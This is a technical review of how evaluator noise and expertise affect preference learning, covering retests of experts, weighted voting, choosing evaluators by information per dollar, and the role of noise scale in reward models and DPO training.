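Experts can also be inconsistent. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored AI-generated business proposals. When experts rescored some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, 25% had fallen by one point and 37.5% had risen by one. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the retest may have been very small. A one-point change also might not change which of two proposals scores higher.

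Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria improved the imitation for one expert, made no difference for another and worsened it for seven. The experts had written the criteria after scoring, so the criteria may have been rationalisations. On average, the model matched experts' exact scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness. These results measure how well one model can imitate experts, not how good the experts are.

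*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) advises against treating experts' labels as ground truth. In its study, three specialists each made 1,050 judgements and sometimes reasonably disagreed.

An AI judge's agreement with people can also mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests AI models on business decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated with people's scores more strongly than people's scores did with one another. *EuroExec* attributes this to the judge exaggerating the differences between good and bad models, but low noise alone could produce the same result. Suppose two people score by the same standard, with independent noise of equal variance, and their scores correlate at 0.5. A noise-free judge using that standard would correlate with each of them at 0.71 without knowing anything they don't.

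### Judging work that is hard to check

The random utility model allows for two outcomes when evaluators judge work beyond their own ability. They may see no difference, and their choices will look like noise, or they may rely on something they can see, such as length or mathematical sophistication, and choose consistently but on the wrong basis. None of the studies here varied the difficulty of the work while keeping the same evaluators, but two address a similar question.

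In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated complex research plans written by AI. The intraclass correlation, which compares agreement about the same plan with the differences between plans, was negative for overall quality. Experts typically disagreed about a single plan by more than the average difference between the two kinds of plan under study. This looks like the first outcome, although the plans may have been about equally good or the rating form may have been poor.

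In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in language processing which of two research ideas had performed better in published experiments. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority was right on 48.9% of pairs, no better than chance, though with 45 pairs the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

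Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The difference is small but too large to be luck, so the researchers shared some preference that did not help them predict results. The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, was right 60% of the time, while the best of five independent coin-tossers would average about 69% on nine pairs. Wen and colleagues found that people often favoured mathematically complex ideas that did not work. The results were at least partly predictable, since a language model trained on the results of earlier experiments was right on 77% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs.

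Years of practice do not guarantee skill. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), expertise develops in fields that have real regularities and give people feedback, and tends to break down in fields that lack them, such as long-range political prediction. Reviewers who never learn whether a research idea worked may only become more confident, while radiologists can improve if they later learn each patient's diagnosis.

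### A procedure for telling expertise from consistency

1. **Retest each evaluator.** Repeat some pairs, taking the precautions against remembered answers described earlier. If the evaluator's standards are stable and they don't remember their choices, a repeat rate of r means that their average accuracy on those pairs is at most (1 + √(2r − 1))/2. Someone who repeats 60% of their choices can't be right more than 72% of the time. A high repeat rate sets no lower limit, so this step can rule expertise out but cannot establish it.

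2. **Ask questions with verified answers.** They should cover the same topics and be about as hard as the real ones. In half of them, the better answer should have the feature that might mislead people, such as a confident style, and in the other half the worse answer should have it. Suppose an evaluator is right on 45 of 50 questions in the first half and 20 of 50 in the second, and the quality gaps are similar in both. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the real gap divided by s. Half their difference, 1.30, is the bias divided by s, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.84. This evaluator gives the confident style about 1.45 times the weight of the real difference in quality, which a single accuracy figure of 65% would hide.

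3. **Use later outcomes where no answer exists yet.** Record the choices, then check them when the patient's diagnosis or the experiment's result arrives. Published results can supply such questions in bulk. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known results. Outcomes depend partly on luck, which makes good evaluators look worse. If the outcome favours the worse option 10% of the time, independently of the evaluator's errors, someone who is right 80% of the time will score 74%.

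4. **Report the results by topic, with their margins of error.** Measuring an accuracy of 75% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 questions, so most projects can afford this for only a few broad topics.

| Retest | Verified answers or outcomes | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Mostly right | Expertise on this topic | Read a small s as expertise here |
| Steady | Near 50% or worse | A bias, or a different idea of "better" | Check the instructions, give feedback and test again |
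| Unsteady | Right more often than not | Real knowledge with noise | Average several judgements |
| Unsteady | Near 50% | Guessing, or differences too small to see | Try easier pairs |

The second and third steps need a fact to check against, such as whether code passes its tests. No later event will show which goldfish poem was better. For questions of taste like this, calling a consistent reader an expert requires a separate decision about whose taste should count.

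## Choosing which evaluator to ask

If we know how noisy each evaluator is, we can weight the judgments we already have and decide whom to ask next. A less noisy evaluator always gets more weight in a vote, but the least noisy evaluator can be a poor choice for measuring how far apart two answers are in utility. Both uses assume that the evaluators share the same utilities, so that the noise scale s measures only noise.

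### Weighting answers already collected

Suppose one of two answers, A and B, is better by 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. An evaluator with noise scale s is exp(1/s) times as likely to vote for A when A is better as when B is. If votes are independent, these ratios multiply and their logarithms add, so each vote moves the log-odds by 1/s towards the answer it favours. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that when votes are independent and each voter's accuracy p is known, no rule does better than weighting each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that it is right.

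An evaluator with s = 0.5 has a weight of 2 and one with s = 2 has a weight of 0.5, so one vote from the first cancels four opposing votes from the second. If the gap were 3 instead of 1, every weight would triple and the same answer would win. A project can therefore weight votes by 1/s without knowing the gap.

Four noisy evaluators are still a poor substitute for the consistent one. Their votes add up to a weight of 2 only when all four agree, which happens 17% of the time. A majority of the four, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right 68% of the time, compared with 88% for the consistent evaluator. Matching that 88% takes more than 20 evaluators with s = 2.

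The rule also fails if evaluators make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine AI judges were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Keeping only the best judge from each of seven model families lowered the figure slightly, to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. On three of the test sets, the best single judge beat every way of combining the votes, including weighting by accuracy. Log-odds weights count a shared mistake once for every judge that makes it, so a project's team should check how often its evaluators are wrong together before adding their weights.

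### Why less noise can mean less information

A perfectly consistent evaluator reveals only the order of two answers, while a noisier one's mistakes also show how far apart they are.

One comparison gives information p(1 − p)/s² about the gap, as the section on fitting utilities explained. To find the best evaluator for a given pair, let z be the gap divided by s. The information is then

z²·p(1 − p)/gap².

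The gap is the same whoever judges the pair, so the best evaluator is the one who makes z²·p(1 − p) largest. The slope of its logarithm is 2/z + 1 − 2p, which is zero when

z·(2p − 1) = 2.

Since p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the solution is z ≈ 2.4. The most informative evaluator therefore has a noise scale of about 0.42 times the gap and picks the better answer about 92% of the time. The table shows the effect of s when the gap is 1.

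| Noise scale s | Picks the better answer | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.283 |
| 0.42 | 0.915 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.059 |

The best evaluator to ask depends on the utility gap between the two items. At a gap of 0.5, an evaluator with noise scale s = 0.25 gives about seven times as much information as one with s = 1. At a gap of 2, the evaluator with s = 1 gives about 20 times as much as the one with s = 0.25.

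Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved more generally that choices with this kind of noise can be arbitrarily more informative about a person's goals than perfectly rational choices. The learner has to know the correct model of the noise, or it will mistake extra noise for a smaller difference in utility between the options.

A noisier evaluator doesn't help if the project only needs to know which answer is better, because a lower s makes every vote more reliable. Nor does it help on pairs where the most consistent evaluator is right less than 92% of the time, since a noisier one would be even further below that peak. The three-day retest in the first section suggested that people favour one answer about four times in five, so the least noisy person is usually the best choice for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. The exceptions are lopsided pairs and very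 consistent evaluators, such as an AI judge at a low temperature.

### Two simulations that seem to disagree

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulated four evaluators with different specialisms. Each evaluator's rationality parameter β (1/s) peaked at 1 in the middle of their specialism and fell towards zero outside it. The evaluators compared short clips of an AI agent balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated figure walk, and the agent learned its reward from their choices. The program sent each comparison either to a random evaluator or to the one with the highest β. The table gives the agent's average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

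| Choice of evaluator | Choice of clips | Cart and pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Clips are similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The first two rows differ by nearly seven standard errors on the walker, which is very unlikely to be luck. On the cart and pole they differ by only 1.7 standard errors, and five more runs could shrink the gap considerably. Choosing similar clips was meant to avoid comparisons that span two specialisms, which no evaluator could judge well, but on the cart and pole it may have produced too many uninformative pairs.

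*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that always asking the evaluator with the highest β was not the best policy. The program in the study learned how much diners value a restaurant's cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. For each of 100 random pairs of restaurants, it could ask any of 21 simulated evaluators, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Before each question, it calculated how much each evaluator's answer would improve its estimates on average, and asked the evaluator with the largest expected improvement. Over 100 repetitions, this did better than always asking the evaluator with β = 4, always asking the one with β = 1, or choosing at random.

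The program tended to choose evaluators with a high β at first and a lower β later. Early on, either restaurant in a pair could have been the better one, so a reliable answer ruled out many possibilities. Once the order was nearly certain, only mistakes could give more information about the size of the gap. Barnett and colleagues warn that the common method of choosing questions to rule out as many possibilities as possible favours a high β even when that doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

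The large gaps in utility explain much of the result. The diners' weights ranged from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so a typical gap was about 30. The ideal β for a gap of that size is 0.08. Even the noisiest evaluator who was not choosing at random had β = 0.2, and would pick the better restaurant more than 99% of the time. Nearly all the evaluators were therefore too consistent for their choices to reveal the size of a typical gap. People judging poems are unlikely to be that consistent.

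The studies also differ in what they compared and measured. Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared choosing the evaluator with the highest β with choosing one at random, which often meant asking someone outside their specialism. They did not test selection by expected information. Their reward model treated every choice as equally noisy, so it could not learn from the pattern of a noisy evaluator's mistakes as Barnett and colleagues' program could. They measured the agent's final reward, which may depend mostly on getting the order of behaviours right. Barnett and colleagues measured the accuracy of the weights, including their size.

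The two results are therefore compatible. Asking the most reliable evaluator makes sense when the order matters most, when the fitting method ignores β, or when the alternative is someone close to guessing. Choosing the evaluator by expected information is better when the sizes of the gaps matter and each β is known well enough to use in the fit.

### Choosing the pair as well

A project that can choose which answers to compare has less reason to look for a noisy evaluator. Suppose A is better than B by 3, and a specialist has s = 0.25. The gap is 12 noise scales, so comparing A and B directly gives almost no information about its size. If the project can find four answers spaced evenly between A and B, it can ask the specialist about the five neighbouring pairs, each with a gap of 2.4 noise scales. Adding the five estimates measures the whole gap as precisely as asking the ideal evaluator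 about A and B directly, for the same total number of comparisons. This works only if suitable intermediate answers exist and the log-odds add along the chain.

Shared features help too. Suppose a perfectly consistent diner prefers a restaurant that is two points cleaner to one that is three points spicier, but not to one that is four points spicier. If utility is a weighted sum of the two features, a point of cleanliness is worth between 1.5 and 2 points of spiciness. Enough such questions would determine the ratio, even though the diner never makes a mistake.

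Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the evaluator together. Their model gives each evaluator a separate β for each topic. At every step, the program picks the combination that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible feature weights. They prove that the evaluator with the highest β is not always the most informative, and suggest that questions about law should not go only to lawyers. That advice holds only if the lawyers are right more than about 92% of the time on the pairs in question and the other evaluators have the same utilities as the lawyers.

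They tested the method with 20 simulated evaluators and with the PRISM dataset. For PRISM, they estimated β for 14 groups of annotators on 22 topics, trained reward models on up to 5,000 comparisons, and had each model choose the best of two to four answers to a prompt. The last two columns give people's average rating of the chosen answers, on a 100-point scale, when the program selected 50 or 100 comparisons at a time.

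| What the program chose | Error in simulated weights | PRISM rating, batches of 50 | PRISM rating, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Evaluators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |

In the simulation, choosing pairs helped more than choosing evaluators, and choosing both helped most. On PRISM, the gains were small. Choosing evaluators alone raised the rating by 0.6 points in one case and lowered it by 0.2 in the other, and choosing both added 0.5 to 1 point over random selection. The estimates of β may have limited the gains, because Liu and colleagues fixed every group's β at 1 on the first topic, which assumes that all the groups are equally consistent on it.

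Rough estimates of β may be good enough for choosing which evaluator to ask. In another simulation, the true β values lay between 0 and 2, and the program's performance remained stable even when it selected evaluators using values with random errors of up to 3 added. However, the test covered only overestimates, and the program would never question an evaluator wrongly given a β of zero.

### Questions that cost something

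Answers were free in all of these simulations. The hidden utility bandit, a model by Freedman and colleagues, adds a fee for each question and lets the learner choose not to ask. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner pulls one of several arms at each step, and each arm gives a random reward. Here each arm produces an item whose utility the learner receives but cannot see. Instead of pulling an arm, the learner can pay an evaluator to compare two items. Each question therefore costs the fee plus the utility the learner would have received from pulling an arm.

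Their method, active teacher selection, keeps a list of possible utilities and arm probabilities, weighted by how well each fits the evidence. Before each step, it simulates many futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Barnett and colleagues' program planned only one answer ahead. Planning further ahead matters because an answer may be worth requesting only if it changes many later decisions.

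In the first test, a program each day either recommended papers from one of three conferences or asked one of three professors which kind of paper was more relevant. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 25 runs of 1,000 days on each of 20 versions of the problem, active selection earned more than programs that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped learning. The program also did better when it could choose the professor than when it was given one at random.

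This does not show that noisy professors are useful. Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with β = 0.01 can reveal the size of a gap, but at a gap of 3, measuring it to within 1 would take about 150,000 questions. The professor with β = 50 would never make a mistake on that pair. The ideal β for that gap would be 0.8, and no professor on the panel was close to it. The benefit of choosing probably came from avoiding the two professors who were guessing or nearly guessing. The programs that stopped learning were also weak competition, because they based their utilities on answers from the professor with β = 0.01.

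The second test was the simulated vaccine trial mentioned earlier. At each step, the program either gave a patient one of two vaccines or no vaccine, or paid for a test that compared two symptoms. Freedman and colleagues priced a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. Active selection found the better vaccine with few tests, while the programs with a fixed exploration period found it but tested too much. A program that assigned the three options at random and never tested earned slightly more than active selection, but it never learned which vaccine was better. Whether testing was worthwhile therefore depends on how valuable that knowledge is after the trial ends.

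The fees hardly mattered in this trial. After conversion to units of utility, the fee for a PCR test was 0.31, while giving a patient the better vaccine was worth 7.5 on average, so the main drawback of a test was the lost turn. When Freedman and colleagues raised the professors' fees in the first problem, the program asked less often and took longer to find the best conference. The paper also gives bounds on the number of questions needed, but they are unsuitable for planning because the upper bound falls as the required confidence rises, when it should rise too.

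### Information per dollar

A simpler approach is to divide the information in an answer by its price. Suppose a crowd worker with s = 2 charges $0.20 per comparison, a trained evaluator with s = 0.5 charges $1, and a specialist with s = 0.25 charges $3. The table shows how much information about the gap each evaluator provides per dollar.

| Gap in utility | Crowd worker | Trained evaluator | Specialist |
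|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

The specialist is the best value for close pairs, the trained evaluator for middling ones and the crowd worker for lopsided ones.

If only the order matters, the useful quantity is the average log-odds that a vote adds in favour of the truth,

(2p − 1)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

The expected log-likelihood ratio in favor of the correct order, per comparison, always rises as the noise scale s falls. At a gap of 1, it is 3.86 for the specialist, 1.52 for the trained evaluator and 0.12 for the crowd worker. Per dollar, it is 1.29, 1.52 and 0.61, so the trained evaluator is the best value at this gap. The crowd worker is not the best value for finding the order at any of the three gaps.

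*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct AI systems that label images, notes that ranking evaluators by benefit per dollar is not generally the best policy over several steps. The ranking also leaves out fixed costs, such as training a specialist. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Depending on their prices and errors, the best share of items for the expensive rater can range from none to all. Picking particular items for the expensive rater beats random selection only if the cheap rater is much less accurate on some items than on others.

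### Who stops being asked

The evidence for choosing evaluators by β comes mostly from simulations in which all evaluators shared the same utilities and the program was given each β. When real evaluators have different utilities, their disagreement can distort the choice of whom to ask.

Suppose most evaluators share one set of utilities, and a minority agrees with them on half the pairs but has the opposite preferences on the other half. If every pair has a utility gap of 1, a minority member with s = 0.5 agrees with the majority 88% of the time on the first half and 12% on the second, which averages 50%. Their β is therefore zero when measured against the majority's utilities, even though they are as consistent as anyone else. Every method described here would then stop asking them, and the fitted utilities would move closer to the majority's, with no new answers from the minority to correct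 them.

Freedman and colleagues warn that β estimates could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that expert evaluators may cost more because they belong to privileged groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for bias and setting rules for how questions are divided among evaluators. A retest would also reveal the error in this example.

### A procedure that includes cost

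1. Decide whether the project needs only the order of the answers or also the sizes of the gaps.

2. Check for bias and for different preferences before using β. If groups want different things, fit their utilities separately and choose evaluators within each group. Otherwise, still guarantee every group a minimum share of the questions.

3. Run a pilot to get rough values of β for each topic and rough gaps for typical pairs. The best choice of question depends on the very quantities the project is trying to learn. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, review ways round this, including starting from a guess and updating it after each batch, or averaging over a range of plausible values.

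4. For each pair, calculate the benefit of asking each available evaluator and divide it by the full price, including any time lost. Use (2p − 1)·ln(p/(1 − p)) for the order and p(1 − p)/s² for the size of the gap. If the gap is very uncertain, average over its plausible values. When the most consistent evaluator finds a pair too easy, look for a closer pair before looking for a noisier evaluator.

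5. Assign most of the batch by this ranking and perhaps a tenth at random. The random part gives evaluators with low estimates a chance to prove them wrong, and shows whether the selection does better than chance.

6. Refit the utilities and the β values together, then repeat from step 4. Stop when the decisions that another batch could change are worth less than the batch costs.

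## Training a model on rewards learned from noisy evaluators

Choosing evaluators well reduces noise but does not remove it, and the remaining noise affects any chatbot trained on the results. A reward model fitted with the noise scale s fixed at 1 learns u/s instead of the utility u, so the same difference in quality produces a smaller difference in score where evaluators were noisier.

### How far training moves the chatbot

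Developers usually train the chatbot to maximise its average score minus k times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, where k is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(score/k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling cancels when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by

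exp((u_A − u_B)/(s·k)).

The table gives this factor for a utility gap of 1.

| Noise scale s | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 12 |

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. With k = 1, the trained model gives A rather than B 88% of the time if s = 0.5 and 62% if s = 2, the same rates at which the evaluators preferred A. With a weaker penalty, it gives A more often than the evaluators preferred it.

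If s is the same on every topic, a developer can compensate for it by changing k, because only the product s·k matters. But if evaluators have s = 0.5 on medical questions and s = 2 on poems, no single k will make equal utility gaps have equal effects on both topics. Quadrupling the scores for poems would fix this, but a developer cannot learn the ratio between the two scales from comparisons within each topic.

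Training therefore moves the chatbot furthest where evaluators are consistent, whether or not they are right. The biased evaluator described earlier had s = 0.25 and saw the worse answer as better by 1. With k = 1, training on that evaluator's choices multiplies the odds of the worse answer by 55, while training on the choices of the unbiased evaluator with s = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by only 2.7.

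A developer may want training to move the model less on a question that divides people. In the earlier example, 70% of people favour A by 3 and 30% favour B by 3, so the pooled gap is 0.76. Training then multiplies the odds of A by 2.1, compared with 20 if it used only the majority's choices. The noise scale s has no direct effect on a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, because dividing every score for a prompt by s doesn't change their order.

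### The beta in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let L be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one. At the optimum, L equals the score gap divided by k, so DPO uses k·L as the gap. With noise scale s, the evaluator prefers the chosen answer with probability σ(k·L/s).

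DPO papers write the coefficient of L as β. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that this β equals k/s, and that the usual version sets s = 1, so β = k. DPO's β is therefore mainly the strength of the penalty and differs from the rationality parameter β, which is 1/s.

Suppose k = 1, s = 2 and the utility gap is 1, so the evaluators' log-odds are 0.5. With β = k/s = 0.5, the fit gives L = 1, and the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, as they would with noise of scale 1. With β left at 1, L is 0.5 and the factor is 1.6.

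These figures describe the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to L starts at β/2, so a lower β also means smaller steps. When Kruzhilov trained a language model with 4 billion parameters using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but the model hardly changed at very small values of β.

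The peak follows from a simple model in which training stalls once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ. In this model, the chatbot never leaves its starting point when β is below 2τ, and it moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW hide part of this effect. Kruzhilov proposes a loss that has the same optimum but whose initial step size doesn't depend on β. A developer who keeps the standard loss and lowers β to allow for noisy evaluators should also retune the learning rate.

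### Assuming the wrong rationality

Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when a learner assumes the wrong rationality parameter. Their work is older and concerns agents moving through simple simulated worlds, not language models. It includes three propositions:

1. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the learner becomes.
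3. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The first proposition is too strong. If someone picks an option worth 0.8 over one worth 0.6, a reward function that widens the gap between them makes that choice more probable than the true reward function does. However, the true reward function always gives a correct choice between two options a probability of at least one half. The proof of the second proposition covers the extremes of β. With β = 0 the learner learns nothing, and with a very high β it rejects any reward function that contradicts even one choice.

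The third proposition explains why overestimating rationality did more harm in the tests than underestimating it. Suppose one option has a reward 1 higher than another, and a person with β = 1 picks it in 7 of 10 comparisons. The table shows how strongly these choices favour the true gap over the hypothesis that the options are equal.

| Assumed β | Evidence from the ten choices |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 1 for the true gap |
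| 1 | 2.2 to 1 for the true gap |
| 5 | 3,400 to 1 against the true gap |

A correct choice can at most double the odds in favour of the true gap, but a mistake can reduce them by an arbitrarily large factor.

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring towards a low β, but this does not apply directly to chatbots. Their reward functions had a fixed overall size, whereas a reward model's scores can grow or shrink to make up for a wrong β. If the assumed β is five times too high, the fitted gaps between scores are five times too small, and training changes the chatbot less than intended. If β is too low, the gaps are too large and training changes the chatbot too much. But rescaling the scores cannot correct wrong ratios between evaluators' β values.

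In simulations, an agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the learner inferred the reward for each colour from five pieces of feedback. Regret was the share of the possible improvement over random movement that the agent missed by following the learned rewards. Assuming too low a β increased the error in the learned rewards but barely raised regret.

They also simulated people with systematic biases, who gave feedback by steering the agent themselves. Fitting β lowered regret when these people neglected later rewards or cared mostly about the most intense moments. For a person with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner used an exact model of the biases, each with an error margin of about 0.1. Fitting β did not help when people misjudged the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β then varied from one reward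 function to another, and in extreme cases every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally badly. Fitting β can reduce the weight the learner gives to biased feedback, but it does not identify the direction of the bias.

Seven people then took part in a user study. For each of five assigned reward functions, they steered the agent five times and compared five pairs of paths. The researchers made steering difficult by having the agent move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person did nothing. They fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Fitting β improved the learned rewards when people steered (p = 0.02) and when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, fitting β made no detectable difference (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. The 35 trials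 came from only seven people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate. It is also of limited relevance to chatbots, whose evaluators mostly make comparisons and are far from perfect.

### A noise scale for each prompt

In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues used their prompt-specific noise scale, q, in DPO. Dividing the score gap by q gives each prompt its own DPO coefficient, β/q.

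They also use the strength of each preference, which annotators had rated from 1 to 3. The rating becomes a margin m, the amount by which the chosen answer should lead. The main version of the method puts

(D − m)/q

into the logistic function, where D is the score gap implied by the chatbot's current probabilities. A larger q leaves the target m alone but makes the loss less sensitive to missing it. Another version uses D/q − m, which raises the target to m·q. With a rating of 3 and q = 2, the target is 3 in the main version and 6 in the other.

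A single comparison cannot identify q, because a change in D can offset any change in q. Several comparisons for the same prompt can identify it if their margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers, one per answer. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Adding the first two values of (D − m)/q and subtracting the third cancels the unknown score gaps and leaves 1/q. If the last margin were 2, the margins would also cancel, and q could take any value.

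Even this result assumes that we know each value of (D − m)/q, when the data contain only choices and ratings. Real datasets rarely meet the condition anyway. HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, has 22,756 prompts in the version used for training. All but 644 have only one pair of answers, and just 12 satisfy the condition. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit one network that predicts q from the prompt, so that similar prompts share information:

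1. Split the prompts into five groups.
2. Train five pilot chatbots, each on four of the groups, with margins but with q = 1.
3. Use each pilot to calculate D for the group it did not train on.
4. Hold these values of D fixed and fit the network. It keeps q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, and a penalty pulls q towards 1.
5. Freeze the network and train the final chatbot.

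The strongest version also divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length. Without this step, the fitted q can depend partly on length. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with the same margins and the same score gaps per token, and prove that the prompt whose answers vary more in length gets the larger q.

### Which part of the method helped

The table separates the effects of the method's components on a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. The middle columns give win rates against ordinary DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, judged by a reward model, with ties counted as half a win. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1.

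| Training method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Margins | 58.1% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margins and prompt scale | 59.4% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| All three | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

Adding the prompt scale to margins alone gained only about one percentage point. Adding it to margins and length normalisation together gained 6 points on the 400 prompts, nearly 9 points on the 800 prompts and 4 points on AlpacaEval. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the chatbot with the learned scale beat the one with q = 1 in 57.7% of cases, with a 95% range of 54.3% to 61.0%.

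The scale seems to help even without length normalisation. In a chatbot with 1 billion parameters, adding it to margins alone raised the win rate from 50.5% to 58.8% on the 400 prompts and from 50.6% to 55.9% on the 800. The 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained without length normalisation used a scale taken from pilots with 1 billion parameters, so the comparisons with and without length normalisation are not equivalent.

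The main results come from one training seed, and the ranges reflect only variation from the choice of test prompts. The researchers also used the 400 prompts to select the best 8-billion-parameter version, so the 800-prompt result is the fairer test. The pilots add a good deal of computation, and a comparison with DPO at equal total computation has yet to be done.

The fitted q could also reflect difficult tasks or errors in the pilots, so Khorasani and colleagues do not equate it with human noise. Another of their experiments supports this caution by showing that q can improve training even when it measures almost nothing about the annotators. They set q using a network trained to predict how widely annotators' ratings of a pair were spread. On prompts the network had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread. The resulting chatbot still won 56.0%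 of the 400 comparisons against DPO, compared with 50.5% for margins alone.

### Labels that point the wrong way

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) models noise separately for each comparison, giving each one a weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded choice is w times its probability in the fitted model plus (1 − w) times the probability of the opposite choice. The label is taken as correct when w is 1, ignored when w is 0.5 and reversed when w is 0. Crowd-BT uses the same formula with a weight for each evaluator instead of each comparison.

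A single label gives little evidence of its own reliability. Luo and colleagues prove that if the true utilities are known and a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, the best possible test for reversal is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the gap between the two options' utilities, measured in noise scales. That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every reversed label among 10,000 comparisons would require every gap to be around ln 10,000, or 9.2 noise scales.

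The method therefore keeps w at 1 unless the label clearly conflicts with the fitted model's prediction. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed, its win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and was higher than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. However, those labels were reversed artificially. In real data, a label that conflicts strongly with the model's prediction may be a sincere minority preference, as with evaluators who seem to reverse the scale.

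### Noise and the gain from more data

Training too hard on an imperfect reward model eventually makes a chatbot worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the KL divergence allowed from the starting model, K. They assume that utilities are normally distributed across answers with standard deviation v, and that a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in utility is then at most

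v·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The K part of this limit matches the formula for the odds. If the reward model has learned u/s exactly, training with penalty k raises average utility by v²/(s·k) and produces a divergence of K = v²/(2s²k²), so the gain is v·√(2K). Doubling s halves the gain if k is fixed but doesn't change it if K is fixed, because halving k then offsets the extra noise. A developer who sets K instead of k therefore corrects for a common noise scale without knowing it. But topics with more consistent evaluators still use more of the allowed divergence.

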